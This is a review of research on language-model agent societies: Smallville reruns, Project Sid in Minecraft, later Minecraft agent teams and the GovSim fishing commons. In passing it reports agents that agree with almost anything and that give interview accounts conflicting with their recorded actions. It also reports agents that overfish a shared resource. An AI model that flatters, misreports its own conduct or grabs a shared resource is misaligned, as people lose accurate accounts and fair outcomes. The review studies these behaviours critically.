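Klaus is probably the best individual example. He told the interviewer that on a typical weekday he often works in the library until about six, so he is unlikely to have been at the café at five out of habit. The researchers write that Maria invited him, but when they asked Klaus about the party, he said that Isabella had. Both may have invited him. If Isabella did so first, Maria's invitation was still a social act, but he already knew about the party.

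### The case for seeding

These events required little coordination from the agents. Isabella announced a fixed time and place, and each guest could respond without knowing what the others would do. If Rajiv had come, nobody else would have needed to change their plans. Maria's help with the decorations and her date with Klaus involved more coordination, because in each case one agent made a request and another adjusted its plans. But the date depended on a crush that the researchers had written.

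*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) helps show how complex the agents need to be to produce the headline numbers. Itkin asked the language model DeepSeek to decide, in various situations, whether an agent would pass the invitation along and whether it would attend. He then fitted a simple rule to each set of answers. The first gives the probability of telling an acquaintance, which rises with the closeness of the tie, and the second gives the probability of attending. Finally, he simulated two days of the news spreading through a network of 25 agents that followed only these rules.

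When each agent had about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 attended, compared with 13 and 5 in Smallville. So a group can produce roughly these totals by simple word of mouth, without reflections or detailed daily plans. The results still depend on the language model, because its answers determined the two probabilities. But the totals alone are not evidence that Smallville's more elaborate architecture was necessary.

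Itkin did not have Smallville's real network of acquaintances, so he assumed one, and his result depends heavily on that assumption. If each agent has four acquaintances, only about 7 agents hear the news. With ten acquaintances each, about 19 do, and if every informed agent can talk to everyone, all 25 do. The original starting density works out to four acquaintances per agent. At that density, the news would reach far fewer than 13 agents through existing friendships, and much of the rest of the spread would have to come from meetings between strangers during the run. Choi and colleagues' table gives an average of between seven and eight acquaintances, which is enough for the news to have spread through existing friendships alone. How strongly the total of 13 supports emergence therefore depends on how many friends the agents already had in their biographies.

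The college dormitory has a bathroom for one person, but some agents walked in while another was using it. Park and colleagues suspect that the model treated it as a bathroom for several people, like those in most dormitories. They suggest renaming it a "one-person bathroom". Sharing a bathroom is a small coordination problem, and the agents failed at it when the text left out the relevant rule, whereas the party's time and place were stated in the text.

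The guest list and the way the news spread emerged from the agents' interactions, while the occasion, time, place and Isabella's motive for hosting were set in advance. Whether the invitations were also emergent depends on how explicitly Isabella's starting text told her to invite people. A stricter test would leave the time and place for the agents to agree on.

### Agents that rarely say no

Park and colleagues also thought the agents were too polite and cooperative. Mei Lin, for example, often greeted her husband John formally, asked about his day, and ended by saying it had been good talking to him as always. They attributed this to the model's instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a language model to follow instructions and give helpful answers, rather than to anything they had written into the agents.

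Isabella was just as accommodating about her party. Other agents proposed adding a Shakespearean reading or a professional networking event, and she rarely refused, even though these ideas had little to do with her character. Over time, her interests shifted towards theirs. When the researchers asked whether she liked English literature, she replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" The harness probably reinforced this shift each time it refreshed her description from her memories.

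Agreeableness of this kind is easy to mistake for coordination. Suppose Ruth accepts Paul's invitation to supper, then accepts Clara's invitation to a concert at the same hour. Her first yes is then weak evidence that she had planned her evening around Paul's. To coordinate with both of them, she would have to refuse one or suggest another time. Isabella's party had no rival event, so the run doesn't test whether her guests would handle such a conflict.

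The same tendency can make a group seem more united than it is. John told an interviewer that he, Tom and their neighbour Yuriko had all agreed to vote for Sam. In another conversation, Tom told Isabella that he did not like Sam and thought him out of touch with the community. Tom may have changed his mind between the two conversations, but John's account is not good evidence that the three had agreed.

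Agreeableness cannot explain the whole party, because it mostly affects what agents say, and the guests also had to walk to the café. But it may explain why some of the four absentees expressed interest. A model trained to be agreeable is likely to sound interested in almost any party an interviewer mentions, so some of the four may have stayed away because they never wanted to go, rather than because they lost track of the invitation.

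## Running Smallville again under changed conditions

Choi and colleagues reran Smallville to test the idea from psychology that signs of infectious disease make people withdraw from other people. They kept the 25 agents, the map and Isabella's party, but ran the agents on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They simulated 13 February three times and split each simulation into two branches a minute before midnight. In one branch, every agent read a newspaper article about a swine flu epidemic before planning the next day. In the other, the agents planned without any news.

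Both branches of a pair begin 14 February with the same memories, acquaintances and invitations, so any later difference between them must come from the article and the prompt that delivered it, or from chance in the model's answers.

### The party with and without an epidemic

| On 14 February | Flu news, runs 1 / 2 / 3 | Average | No news, runs 1 / 2 / 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the café, 5 to 7 p.m. | 1 / 2 / 1 | 1.33 | 8 / 6 / 8 | 7.33 |
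| Agents who knew of the party at 4:55 p.m. | 13 / 8 / 11 | 10.67 | 13 / 12 / 13 | 12.67 |
| Conversations in the town | 75 / 83 / 63 | 73.67 | 153 / 125 / 150 | 142.67 |
| Conversations between agents who began as strangers | 11 / 16 / 9 | 12 | 49 / 43 / 58 | 50 |
| Minutes per agent in the café, bar, park and shops | 31 / 44 / 15 | 30 | 129 / 94 / 116 | 113 |

All three runs with the flu article scored lower than all three without it on every measure except knowledge of the party. In the first pair of runs, 13 agents knew about the party each time, but eight attended in the run without the article and only one in the run with it. The article mostly changed how agents acted on an invitation they already had.

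The average of 1.33 guests combines one run in which the party went ahead with two in which Isabella postponed it. The researchers counted every agent other than Isabella who was in the café between five and seven. In the first run, the party went ahead, but Carmen Ortiz was the only guest because the others stayed away out of caution. In the second, Latoya Williams and Klaus Mueller were in the café for reasons unrelated to the party. In the third, Sam Moore came because he hadn't heard about the postponement.

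Almost half of the gap in conversations between the two branches may be a by-product of the party. On the 13th the agents held 110 conversations on average. After the flu news the number fell by 37, but in the other branch it rose by 32, probably because the party brought agents together.

As a check, the researchers added a third branch to the first simulation, in which the agents read an article about type 2 diabetes. It gave nearly the same figures as the flu article: a quarter of hospital patients needed intensive care, 7% of those died, and more than two million people might end up in hospital. Thirteen agents knew about the party, seven came, and there were 148 conversations in all. Isabella planned to raise awareness of diabetes at the party. In this one run, alarming medical statistics alone did not keep the agents at home.

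All seven guests also came in that run's branch without news, where the only other guest was Klaus. Since the branches shared only the first day, the guest list seems to have been largely settled by midnight on the 13th, and most agents kept to it unless something gave them a reason to reconsider.

### What the team had to repair

Choi and colleagues changed several parts of the 2023 code, and their reasons for doing so bear on the original result.

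The first problem was invalid output. The harness needs each of the model's answers in a form it can read, such as the name of a place. When an answer didn't fit, the harness used a default that the programmers had written, for example sending the agent to the park. The researchers found that this happened frequently, and fixed it with structured output, which forces the model to answer in a set format. They don't report how often the original run on gpt-3.5-turbo used these defaults. But an agent's presence in the park is weak evidence that the model's answer sent it there, and the park is where Sam and Latoya first met. Their conversation was still unscripted, but they may have met only because a default sent one or both of them to the park.

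The second problem affects the spread of news more directly. When two agents met, the original harness asked the model yes or no whether to start a conversation, and the answer was overly sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Suppose the model leans slightly against Ruth greeting Clara at the market. Ruth may pass Clara in silence every time, until a small rewording of the prompt makes her stop to talk every time.

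Choi and colleagues instead had the model score how natural a conversation would be from 0 to 10. They turned the score into a probability,

p = 0.1 × score

and let a random draw decide. If a rewording moves Ruth's score from 4 to 6, her chance of speaking to Clara rises from 40% to 60%, a noticeable change but no longer a switch from never to always. In Smallville the party invitation travelled only by conversation, so the original totals of 13 informed agents and five guests partly depended on how Park and colleagues happened to phrase this question.

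In the original interviews, the system retrieved a limited set of memories, summarised them and put the summary into the prompt with the question. Choi and colleagues found that this often left out critical information, so they skipped the summary and gave the model up to 1,000 relevant memories in full. Their finding suggests that the original interviews undercounted what agents knew. Park and colleagues checked every "yes" against the memory stream, but a "no" could come from an agent that had heard the news and failed to retrieve it, as Rajiv Patel did with Sam's candidacy. For their own count of who knew about the party, Choi and colleagues inspected the memories by hand.

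They also had the model reason in writing before almost every answer, which made the simulation slower and more expensive but improved individual decisions. They restricted the agents to meeting face to face, because in pilot runs some had tried to arrange meetings on Zoom, which doesn't exist in Smallville. Since the model, the prompts and the code all changed together, we can't tell which raised attendance from five to an average of 7.33. For instance, they prompted the model to include the exact date, time and place of anything scheduled in the next day's plan, so a guest who arrived at five o'clock was following a plan written under that instruction.

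### Sensible caution or a followed instruction

The agents gave good reasons for staying away. Sam said he had helped Isabella set up in the afternoon but stayed home in the evening to reduce his risk of infection. Choi and colleagues take answers like this as evidence that the agents put avoiding disease ahead of company.

However, the prompt that delivered the article also steered the agents towards that choice. It instructed the model to think step by step about how the news might affect the character's behaviour, social interactions and daily activities, and then to rewrite the plan. It also included a line in which the article reminded the character that "a few neighbors had seemed unwell lately". The researchers didn't simulate any infections, so this memory came from the prompt, and several agents later gave it as a reason for their caution. The agents in the branch without news planned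 their day without that line or any instruction to think about their social interactions.

This design is defensible because psychologists run similar experiments on people, who read an alarming article and then make choices. Choi and colleagues adapted their flu article from one of these experiments. The diabetes branch also shows that the agents responded to the content of the news, since a merely obedient agent might have socialised less after any frightening health article. For that branch, though, the researchers print only the article, so it is unclear whether the prompt also mentioned unwell neighbours.

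Better evidence of adaptation is that the agents became less likely to start conversations after the flu news, especially with strangers. The model's scores before the random draw implied that the chance was about 21 percentage points lower when the two agents had begun as strangers and about 11 points lower when they already knew each other. The drop was larger for strangers in all three runs. Neither the article nor the prompt mentioned strangers, and psychologists have found the same pattern in people. This pattern may still come from the training data, which include much writing about the COVID-19 pandemic. The agents talked about masks, hand sanitiser and social distancing, none of which appear in the article.

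The agents' explanations are weaker evidence than their movements. GPT-4.1-mini controlled the agents during the day, but the larger GPT-4.1 answered the interview questions, with up to 1,000 memories in its prompt. Its answers may be plausible reconstructions by a better-informed model. Some answers also conflict with the attendance list. In the second run, Klaus was in the café that evening, but he told the interviewer he had wanted to focus on his research at home. Ayesha Khan said she had met him at the café to discuss research, but she isn't on the list.

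A simpler simulation helps separate the direction of such a response from its size. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) used an epidemic model in which 100 agents, run on a 2023 version of ChatGPT, decided each day whether to stay at home. Their fitted curve put the share of agents going out at about 91% when there were no new cases and about 49% when 2% of the town had caught the virus the day before. Changing "knows about" the virus to "is aware of" it in the prompt made no measurable difference, but changing "knows" to "learns" cut the share going out by about ten percentage points at the same number of cases. Adding a sentence saying that an agent went to work despite having enough savings made agents go out more, although the researchers had expected agents with savings to stay at home more.

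The agents in that model were cautious about rising case numbers under every rewording, but how cautious they were varied. The same may well be true of Smallville, although nobody has reworded the flu prompt to check. Some other results are less stable. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) shifted cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents by 75.2 percentage points just by presenting the same persona differently.

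Choi and colleagues' agents probably drew a sensible conclusion from the article, but they did so when prompted to look for one. An agent that came across the same article among a hundred other memories might have gone to the party anyway. Each agent had also read the article and could stay at home without regard to the others, so the general withdrawal was not coordination. Isabella's postponement involved more coordination. In the third run she told Eddy Lin about it when he visited the café, and he asked her to let him know the new date. Giving the article to Isabella alone would be a harder test, since the warning would have to spread through the town as the invitation had.

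### How far word of mouth reaches

Choi and colleagues varied the agents' circumstances. Itkin simulated the agents with two fitted rules, kept their circumstances fixed, and varied who could talk to whom. The number of agents who heard about the party ranged from about 7 to all 25, depending on the network.

The rule for passing on the invitation was the same in every simulation, so these differences come from the network. When everyone could talk, the agents shared the news willingly enough to inform the whole town. If Itkin's rules are roughly right, half of Smallville's agents missed the invitation mainly because they rarely talked to anyone who had it.

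Itkin explains this with a general theory of when simple rules can replace language-model agents. If every agent reacts to the same public figure, such as an inflation rate, a single average agent can represent the whole population. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. In Smallville, each agent learns only from those it meets, so an average agent would leave out the meetings that determine who hears the news.

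Itkin calls his match with the original only semi-quantitative because he had to assume a network. His rules also reflect DeepSeek's decisions, not those of gpt-3.5-turbo. Choi and colleagues' table of acquaintances could now replace his assumed network, but a fixed network of friends would still leave out conversations between strangers, which could also spread news. Choi and colleagues counted 110 conversations on the first day, 30 of them between agents who had started as strangers.

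The rules also describe attendance less well than they describe the spread of news. About 39% of the informed agents attend in Itkin's simulation. In Choi and colleagues' runs without an epidemic, a larger share attended: 12 or 13 agents knew about the party and six to eight came. In the first run with flu news, 13 knew and one came. Itkin would have to query DeepSeek again and fit a new attendance rule to capture that change, whereas the full agents adjusted after reading one article. This is an advantage of using a language model for every decision, even if simple rules can match the totals on an ordinary day.

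### Other reruns of the town

*Affordable Generative Agents* reports a wider range of results on the same model family as the original. Its agents reuse a stored sequence of actions when a new plan closely matches an old one, and keep short summaries of what they know about one another. These changes cut the text processed in the 25-agent town to 42.7% of the usual amount. Over several runs, between 12 and 17 agents knew about Isabella's party and between 4 and 12 knew about Sam's candidacy.

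The original counts of 13 and 8 fall within these ranges. The count for the candidacy varied threefold across runs, so a single run is a poor guide to how far a piece of news will spread. But the two ranges barely overlap, so the party's lead over the candidacy in the original run was probably not just luck.

The same study tested how varied the agents' behaviour could be. The researchers repeatedly ran the simulation in a smaller town with only Isabella, Maria and Klaus, and counted the different kinds of activity. Eventually no new kinds appeared. The agents' behaviour stayed close to their written profiles, and the randomness in the model's output mostly changed the wording. To get more variety, the researchers inserted random memories into the prompts. After they inserted "toilet is idle", Isabella decided to clean the toilet before her guests arrived.

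Choi and colleagues' guest lists show a similar regularity. Ayesha, Giorgio Rossi, Klaus, Maria and Sam came to the party in all three runs without news. Only Giorgio and Maria knew Isabella at the start, so the invitation spread beyond her existing friends each time. Nobody scripted the guest list, but the same five agents' repeated attendance suggests that their biographies and daily routines determined much of it in advance.

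Another rerun, in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), changed the seeds much more. The researchers put ten agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, into Smallville and simulated two days at Hobbs Cafe five times. Three agents were "norm entrepreneurs", whose role was to promote rules of behaviour. The other seven had conflicting preferences about smoking in public, speaking loudly and tipping. Unlike the Valentine's Day party, this gave the agents something to disagree about, but the researchers had written both the rule-makers and the disputes into the agents' descriptions.

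All of these reruns inside the town kept Hobbs Cafe as a central meeting place, so they can't show how many guests Isabella would attract if she worked somewhere the other agents rarely visited.

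## Project Sid: jobs, rules and religion among agents in Minecraft

The Smallville experiments had at most 25 agents. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), from the start-up Altera, put groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The paper reports that the agents took up different jobs, obeyed and amended a tax law, and spread a religion from town to town, and it presents these results as early progress towards an "AI civilization".

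The agents relied on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, because older models made much less progress in the game. Altera, the company behind the project, has since become Fundamental Research Labs and begun moving from simulations to practical problems, according to Prosus (2025), which led a $30 million investment in it.

### Many modules and one decision

The Smallville harness works through one step at a time, but Minecraft keeps running while the model produces each answer. If a zombie arrives while an agent is planning its day, a harness that has to finish the plan first will respond too late.

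Altera's design, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), therefore runs ten modules at once. Many of them are calls to a language model with different prompts. One module stores and retrieves memories, and another sets goals. The social awareness module interprets what other agents say and do. The action awareness module compares an action's expected result with what happened. Other modules produce speech and carry out actions. All the modules read and write a shared record of the agent's state, but they run at different speeds. Reflexes use small, fast neural networks, while setting a goal takes longer.

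Separate modules can contradict each other. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby replies "Sure thing!" through her speech module, but her action module sends her exploring, and Bob goes mining without a pickaxe. Altera's *What is Project Sid?* describes the same problem in a hierarchy where a queen delegates tasks to managers, who delegate them to workers. One communication failure can disrupt the whole chain.

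PIANO addresses this with a central module called the cognitive controller. A filter selects part of the shared record for the controller, which makes a single high-level decision, such as giving Bob the pickaxe. The harness sends that decision to both the speech and action modules, so Abby is much more likely to do what she says. A single model call could write the words and the action together, but Ahn and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical once an agent must also control its gaze, face and limbs.

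The filter gives the designers considerable influence over behaviour. For instance, they can make agents highly sociable by always letting social information through. The experiments also do not test the controller itself, because even the simplest version of the agents included it.

### How agents judge one another

The amount of evidence behind the social experiments varies widely.

| Experiment | Agents | Length | Runs | Comparison |
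|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading feelings in conversation | 4 | Not stated | 4 | With and without social awareness |
| A chef giving out food | 5 | Not stated | 6 | None |
| Judging who is likeable | 50 | Over 4 hours | Not stated | With and without social modules |
| Taking up jobs | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 per condition | With and without social awareness; three village goals |
| Paying and changing taxes | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 per configuration | Changeable or frozen law; full agents or agents without several modules |
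| Spreading a religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 | None |

Only the experiments on feelings, likeability and jobs include a true ablation of the agents' social abilities.

To test whether an agent could tell who liked it, the researchers put it in a room with three characters whose feelings towards it changed over time. One of them, Lila, was affectionate, then annoyed, then affectionate again. The agent kept a written summary of each character, and a language model scored the summaries from 0 for hate to 10 for love. The scores followed the characters' changing feelings only when social awareness was on.

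The chef had limited food and four hungry companions, some fond of him and others hostile. According to Ahn and colleagues, he gave more to those he thought valued him. But their graph plots his feelings towards the companions, so it is better evidence that he favoured those he liked than that he understood how they felt about him.

In the experiment with 50 agents, each agent had its own personality and could go anywhere and talk to anyone. A language model rated how likeable each agent was from its written traits, which gave its "true" likeability. The same model prompt then rated the impressions that other agents had formed of it. The researchers fitted a straight line:

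perceived likeability = α + β × true likeability

For agents that at least five others had described, β was 0.373 with the social modules and 0.161 without them, while α was about 4.3 in both cases. Agents with the modules would therefore give an agent with a true score of 9 about 7.7, and agents without them would give it about 5.7. For an agent with a true score of 2, the scores would be about 5.1 and 4.6, respectively.

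The reduced agents could still tell pleasant neighbours from unpleasant ones to some extent. The correlation between true and perceived scores was 0.62 for them and 0.81 for the full agents. When the researchers included agents that only one other agent had described, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.65. The social modules mainly made the agents' opinions stronger. Judging by the sample sizes, each version seems to have been run only once, so the difference may also partly be due to chance.

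### Jobs in a village of thirty

In the experiment on jobs, Ahn and colleagues gave all 30 agents the same personality and the same goal, to survive together and create an efficient village community. The agents also started with memories of where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent generated a smaller goal to serve the village. Afterwards, GPT-4o assigned a job to each set of five goals. An agent that kept setting goals about a stable food supply, for example, counted as a farmer.

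With social awareness, the villages had farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and agents largely kept their jobs. Without it, they switched jobs often and tended to choose the same ones. The researchers measured the variety with entropy, which can be written as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents in job i. If all 30 agents farm, H is 0. If five agents do each of six jobs, H is about 2.58. The jobs also matched what agents did in the game: farmers gathered seeds and prepared the soil, while guards crafted fences.

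The prompts helped the agents a good deal in dividing up work. Each agent's description said that it preferred "to work solo" and let others know what it was doing. The prompt for choosing a goal listed what the other agents were doing. It also included the instruction to "Keep the same subgoal unless you don't have one" or have already accomplished it. Agents set a goal every 5 to 10 seconds, so a set of five goals covers less than a minute, and this instruction alone could make an agent look committed to a job.

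But the prompts don't explain why one agent became a miner and another a farmer, since all the agents had identical descriptions. Random variation in the model's answers could have led them to different jobs, but agents in the villages without social awareness had that variation too and still chose similar jobs. Knowing what others were doing therefore seems to have led agents to choose different jobs. It is unclear whether the agents without social awareness were also told to keep their goals. If they were, that instruction cannot be enough to produce stable jobs.

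The jobs that appeared depended on the goal the researchers gave each village. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages told to create a military society, and curators and collectors only in those told to create an artistic one. Interactions between the agents helped distribute the jobs among them.

The experiment measured how varied the jobs were and whether the agents' actions matched them, but not whether specialisation helped the village. It may not have helped, since Altera reported in its introduction to the project that agents advanced fastest in technology when they communicated less and concentrated on their own goals.

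### A tax law and its lobbyists

In the tax experiment, 25 ordinary agents lived under a constitution that required them to deposit 20% of their belongings in community chests. Every two minutes, a signal gave them 20 seconds to make the deposit. Five minutes into each run, the agents gave feedback on the constitution, and another agent, the election manager, turned it into amendments. The ordinary agents then voted, and the amended constitution took effect after ten minutes.

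The researchers also added three influencers to each run. They described anti-tax influencers as believing that the tax rate should be around 5–10%, and pro-tax influencers as believing that it should be at least 25%.

Before the vote, the ordinary agents paid about 20% in tax on average, although there were no police. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the agents changed the rate to 5–10% and then paid 9%. Across the four runs of each kind, payments fell after anti-tax campaigns and rose after pro-tax ones. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed level even though the influencers were still campaigning. This control is good evidence that the agents changed what they paid because the written law changed, as one would expect from a model trained to follow instructions.

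It is less clear whether the influencers persuaded anyone. Ahn and colleagues report that the ordinary agents' feedback and votes moved towards the influencers' position. But the influencers also submitted feedback, so the election manager could have taken the figure "5–10%" directly from them. The ordinary agents still had to vote for the amendment, but a model that tends to agree might approve most proposals. A useful test would let the influencers campaign without submitting feedback.

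The researchers also ran the experiment with agents that lacked their social, goal and grounding modules. These agents paid more tax after the vote whichever side the influencers were on. Because several modules were missing, the result cannot show that social awareness in particular is needed for political influence.

The researchers supplied the first law, the voting procedure, the timetable and the influencers' preferred rates, while the agents gave feedback, worded the amendments and voted.

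### Twenty priests and a Spaghetti Monster

The largest simulation that Ahn and colleagues analysed had 500 agents in six towns and the surrounding countryside. They also tried more than 1,000 agents, but this overloaded the Minecraft server and some agents occasionally stopped responding.

Twenty agents in the town of Meadowbrook were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In these agents' descriptions, the researchers instructed them to spread the faith to as many people as possible and wrote that they "cannot help but continue to invite others". The preaching was therefore scripted, but the other agents had no instructions to listen or repeat what they heard.

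An agent counted as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled. The researchers traced each convert's first exposure to one of these words, which supports the claim that the words passed from agent to agent.

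The measure is much less informative about belief. A farmer who told a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert. Agents could also move up a level but never down, so the number of believers could not fall even if every agent lost interest.

The same run provides some evidence of culture emerging without being seeded. Agents in Woodhaven often discussed environmental projects, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. Rural agents took up fewer such themes per head than agents in towns. The agents' personalities were randomly generated and there was only one run, so the towns may have differed because of which agents started there.

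### How much of the society came from the prompts

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of agent simulations, warns that simulated societies can become "mirrors of instructions" and finds that supposedly emergent effects often disappear or reverse under stricter controls. Altera's chief executive, Robert Yang, acknowledged his team's influence on the agents in Kevin Mitchell's interview *'Digital humans' in a virtual world* (2025): "We essentially prompt them to be pro-social."

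Yang also described an episode that is harder to attribute to the prompts. During one of the team's daily test runs, some agents could not find a few villagers and told the mayor, who decided to organise a search party. The mayor's son, a recent convert to the pasta religion, combined the search with a religious event and persuaded others to plant torches so that the lost villagers could find their way home. According to Yang, the team's only instructions were for the priest to spread his religion and the mayor to run the town. Repeated runs turned out "pretty different", so the episode shows that such behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs.

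The division of jobs withstands the criticism best, because identical prompts cannot explain why agents chose different work, and removing social awareness largely eliminated the differences. The tax results are still evidence that agents follow a changed law, though they show little about how a society might come to have laws. The religion result is evidence only that words spread among the agents.

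These results show little progress towards a civilisation. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot show how institutions such as democracy or money arise from nothing, because the underlying models have already learned about them from people. The society was also fairly uniform because its agents mostly ran on one model. *Emergence World* (2026) addresses this limitation by mixing models from different companies.

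### Agent societies in games since 2024

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest game-like society since Project Sid, and a much bigger one. This public platform has attracted tens of thousands of agents since August 2025. Its rules define the jobs, however. To apply for a better-paid job, an agent needs enough education compared with the rest of the population, good enough housing and sometimes a particular possession. An AI mayor then chooses among the applicants.

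Fan and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.648 between education and wealth, but rules like these make such a link likely. Human users can also give their agents long-term goals and direct commands. The researchers ran ablations with 80 agents per version, but these tested parts of the planning system, not awareness of other agents.

A much smaller group gives better evidence that agents can divide work without assigned roles. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, and let them decide how to share the work. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed in the chat how to divide the tasks. Another replied with a different plan within a minute, and the group soon settled into roles, with one agent looking for food and beds, one mining diamonds, one making tools and one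 preparing a portal. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having exchanged 229 messages and died 605 times.

These agents worked one step at a time. Each wrote a short program, read the result and wrote the next, so it had a program running only about 40% of the time. Long-term coordination in Minecraft therefore doesn't require an architecture like PIANO, at least with a 2026 model. But the agents still showed the mismatch between words and actions that PIANO was meant to prevent. One agent burned to death while carrying twelve units of blaze powder, a vital ingredient, and one second later reported that it was bringing them back. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes.

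The clearest coordination came after an agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, the items needed to open the portal to the dragon. The drowned agent and another teammate told a third agent the items' exact location and when they would vanish. The third agent recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare.

Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, and the model had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training. They also cite a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made tools killed the dragon on a harder setting. So the victory alone does not show that four agents were needed.

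The closest successor to Project Sid's villages is Civ50, an experiment in *Agents in Games* (2026) by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Y Combinator and its partner Olam Labs put 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents into Minecraft for three hours with the goal "Build a thriving civilization." The agents had private messages, a shared workspace and a directory of everyone's names. They created a ration ledger, written rules and permits, and appointed agents to run various operations. The goal did not mention any of these institutions, which are familiar from human history.

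The hierarchy followed the order of the directory, and the first agent listed, Ada, became the leader. Repeating the experiment with the names shuffled would show whether anything besides her place on the list made her leader.

The colony was well organised but not very successful. Of the 34 deaths, 22 came on the first night. The agents then became increasingly cautious, although an agent that died came back to life and lost only what it was carrying. Food remained scarce. After the third night, Ada told the others to stop optional building and distant scouting and to "idle in lit closed shelters" until they received short, productive tasks.

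## GovSim: agents that share a limited resource

In GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents share a lake, and each decides every month how many tons of fish to catch. Each ton earns an agent a thousand dollars and leaves less for the others. An agent that takes more earns more that month, but if all five do so, the fish die out.

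The researchers wrote two other versions with the same arithmetic, one about shepherds who share a pasture and one about factory owners who pollute a river.

### The arithmetic of the lake

The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. After each month's harvest, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses and the simulation ends. Otherwise, the simulation runs for 12 months.

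Piatti and colleagues define the sustainable catch f in month t as the largest total catch x that lets the stock h recover to its level before the harvest:

f(t) = max { x : 2(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

This is half the stock, so a full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. A slightly larger catch quickly depletes the lake.

| Catch per agent | Month | Stock before | Total catch | Left over | After doubling |
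|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | every month | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 12 tons | 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 12 tons | 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 12 tons | 3 | 40 | 40 (of 60 wanted) | 0 | 0 |

When the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the software allocates the fish at random, one ton at a time. If each agent asks for 12 tons a month, it ends up with about 32 tons, compared with 120 over a full year at 10 tons a month. Each agent still has an incentive to overfish because all five share the damage. If one takes 20 tons while the others take 10, it gains an extra 10 tons immediately, and all five then share a stock of 80 tons.

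### How an agreement lasts until the next month

The agents are simplified versions of Smallville's agents. They keep a memory stream and reflect on it, but Piatti and colleagues dropped the detailed daily schedules because an agent makes only one important decision a month.

All five agents choose their catch privately and at the same time. The software, speaking as a "mayor", then announces each agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. Afterwards, the harness prompts the model to write down, from each agent's point of view, anything from the conversation that the agent needs to remember for planning. One resulting memory is that the community agreed on a maximum of 10 tons per person. The harness can include this memory in later prompts for reflection and choosing a catch.

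This written note preserves an agreement from month to month. Nothing enforces the agreement, although the mayor's report shows who has broken it. The experimenters supplied that monitoring, which real fishing communities have to organise for themselves. None of the experiments removed memory or reflection, so it is unclear whether reflection has any effect beyond the note's.

The instructions tell each agent to optimise its income "in the long run" and suggest using the chat to negotiate, although the researchers say they worded them to avoid nudging agents towards either greed or cooperation. The instructions also include an example in which five fishermen take 30 tons from a stock of 90 and the lake recovers to 100. A model that simply copied this example would take a safe six tons.

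### Which models kept the resource going

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, with all five agents running on the same model. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted the full 12 months.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
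| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The other models, including GPT-3.5 and all the Llama models, never kept any resource going for a year. Most used up the resource in the first month. Their agents never had a chance to negotiate, because the first harvest comes before the first conversation.

Bad arithmetic does not fully explain these failures. In a separate test, the researchers asked single models how much each fisherman could catch without shrinking the stock, assuming that all caught the same amount. Llama-3-70B answered correctly every time. But when they asked it only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount in 4% of cases. GPT-4o showed a similar gap in the river scenario. It found the limit in 73% of cases without being told to assume equal shares, but respected it in 9%.

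### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

One remedy uses universalization, the idea from moral philosophy of judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues told each agent, through a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. They gave the correct amount for the current stock.

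On average, groups that had not already lasted the full year survived four months longer. Llama-3-70B survived twelve months instead of one at the lake and the river, but still failed in the first month on the pasture.

The hint combines a moral idea with a number, the calculated catch limit. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried other forms of social reasoning in the prompt and concluded that the improvement came mainly from the number. The original results support this. Without the hint, GPT-4o agents already kept the lake from collapsing for 12 months, but they fished too little, catching about 71 tons each over the year, compared with 117 with the hint. Telling them the limit could have led them to catch more, while an appeal to restraint is unlikely to have done so.

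### What the agents talked about, and what talking changed

Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort every utterance from the four most successful models into categories. Negotiation, which included persuading, seeking consensus and disagreeing, made up 54% of utterances according to one passage of the paper and 62% according to another. Nearly all the rest shared information, identified problems or proposed solutions, and about 1% were excuses or punishments. One of the researchers checked 100 utterances by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo's finer labels on 72% of them.

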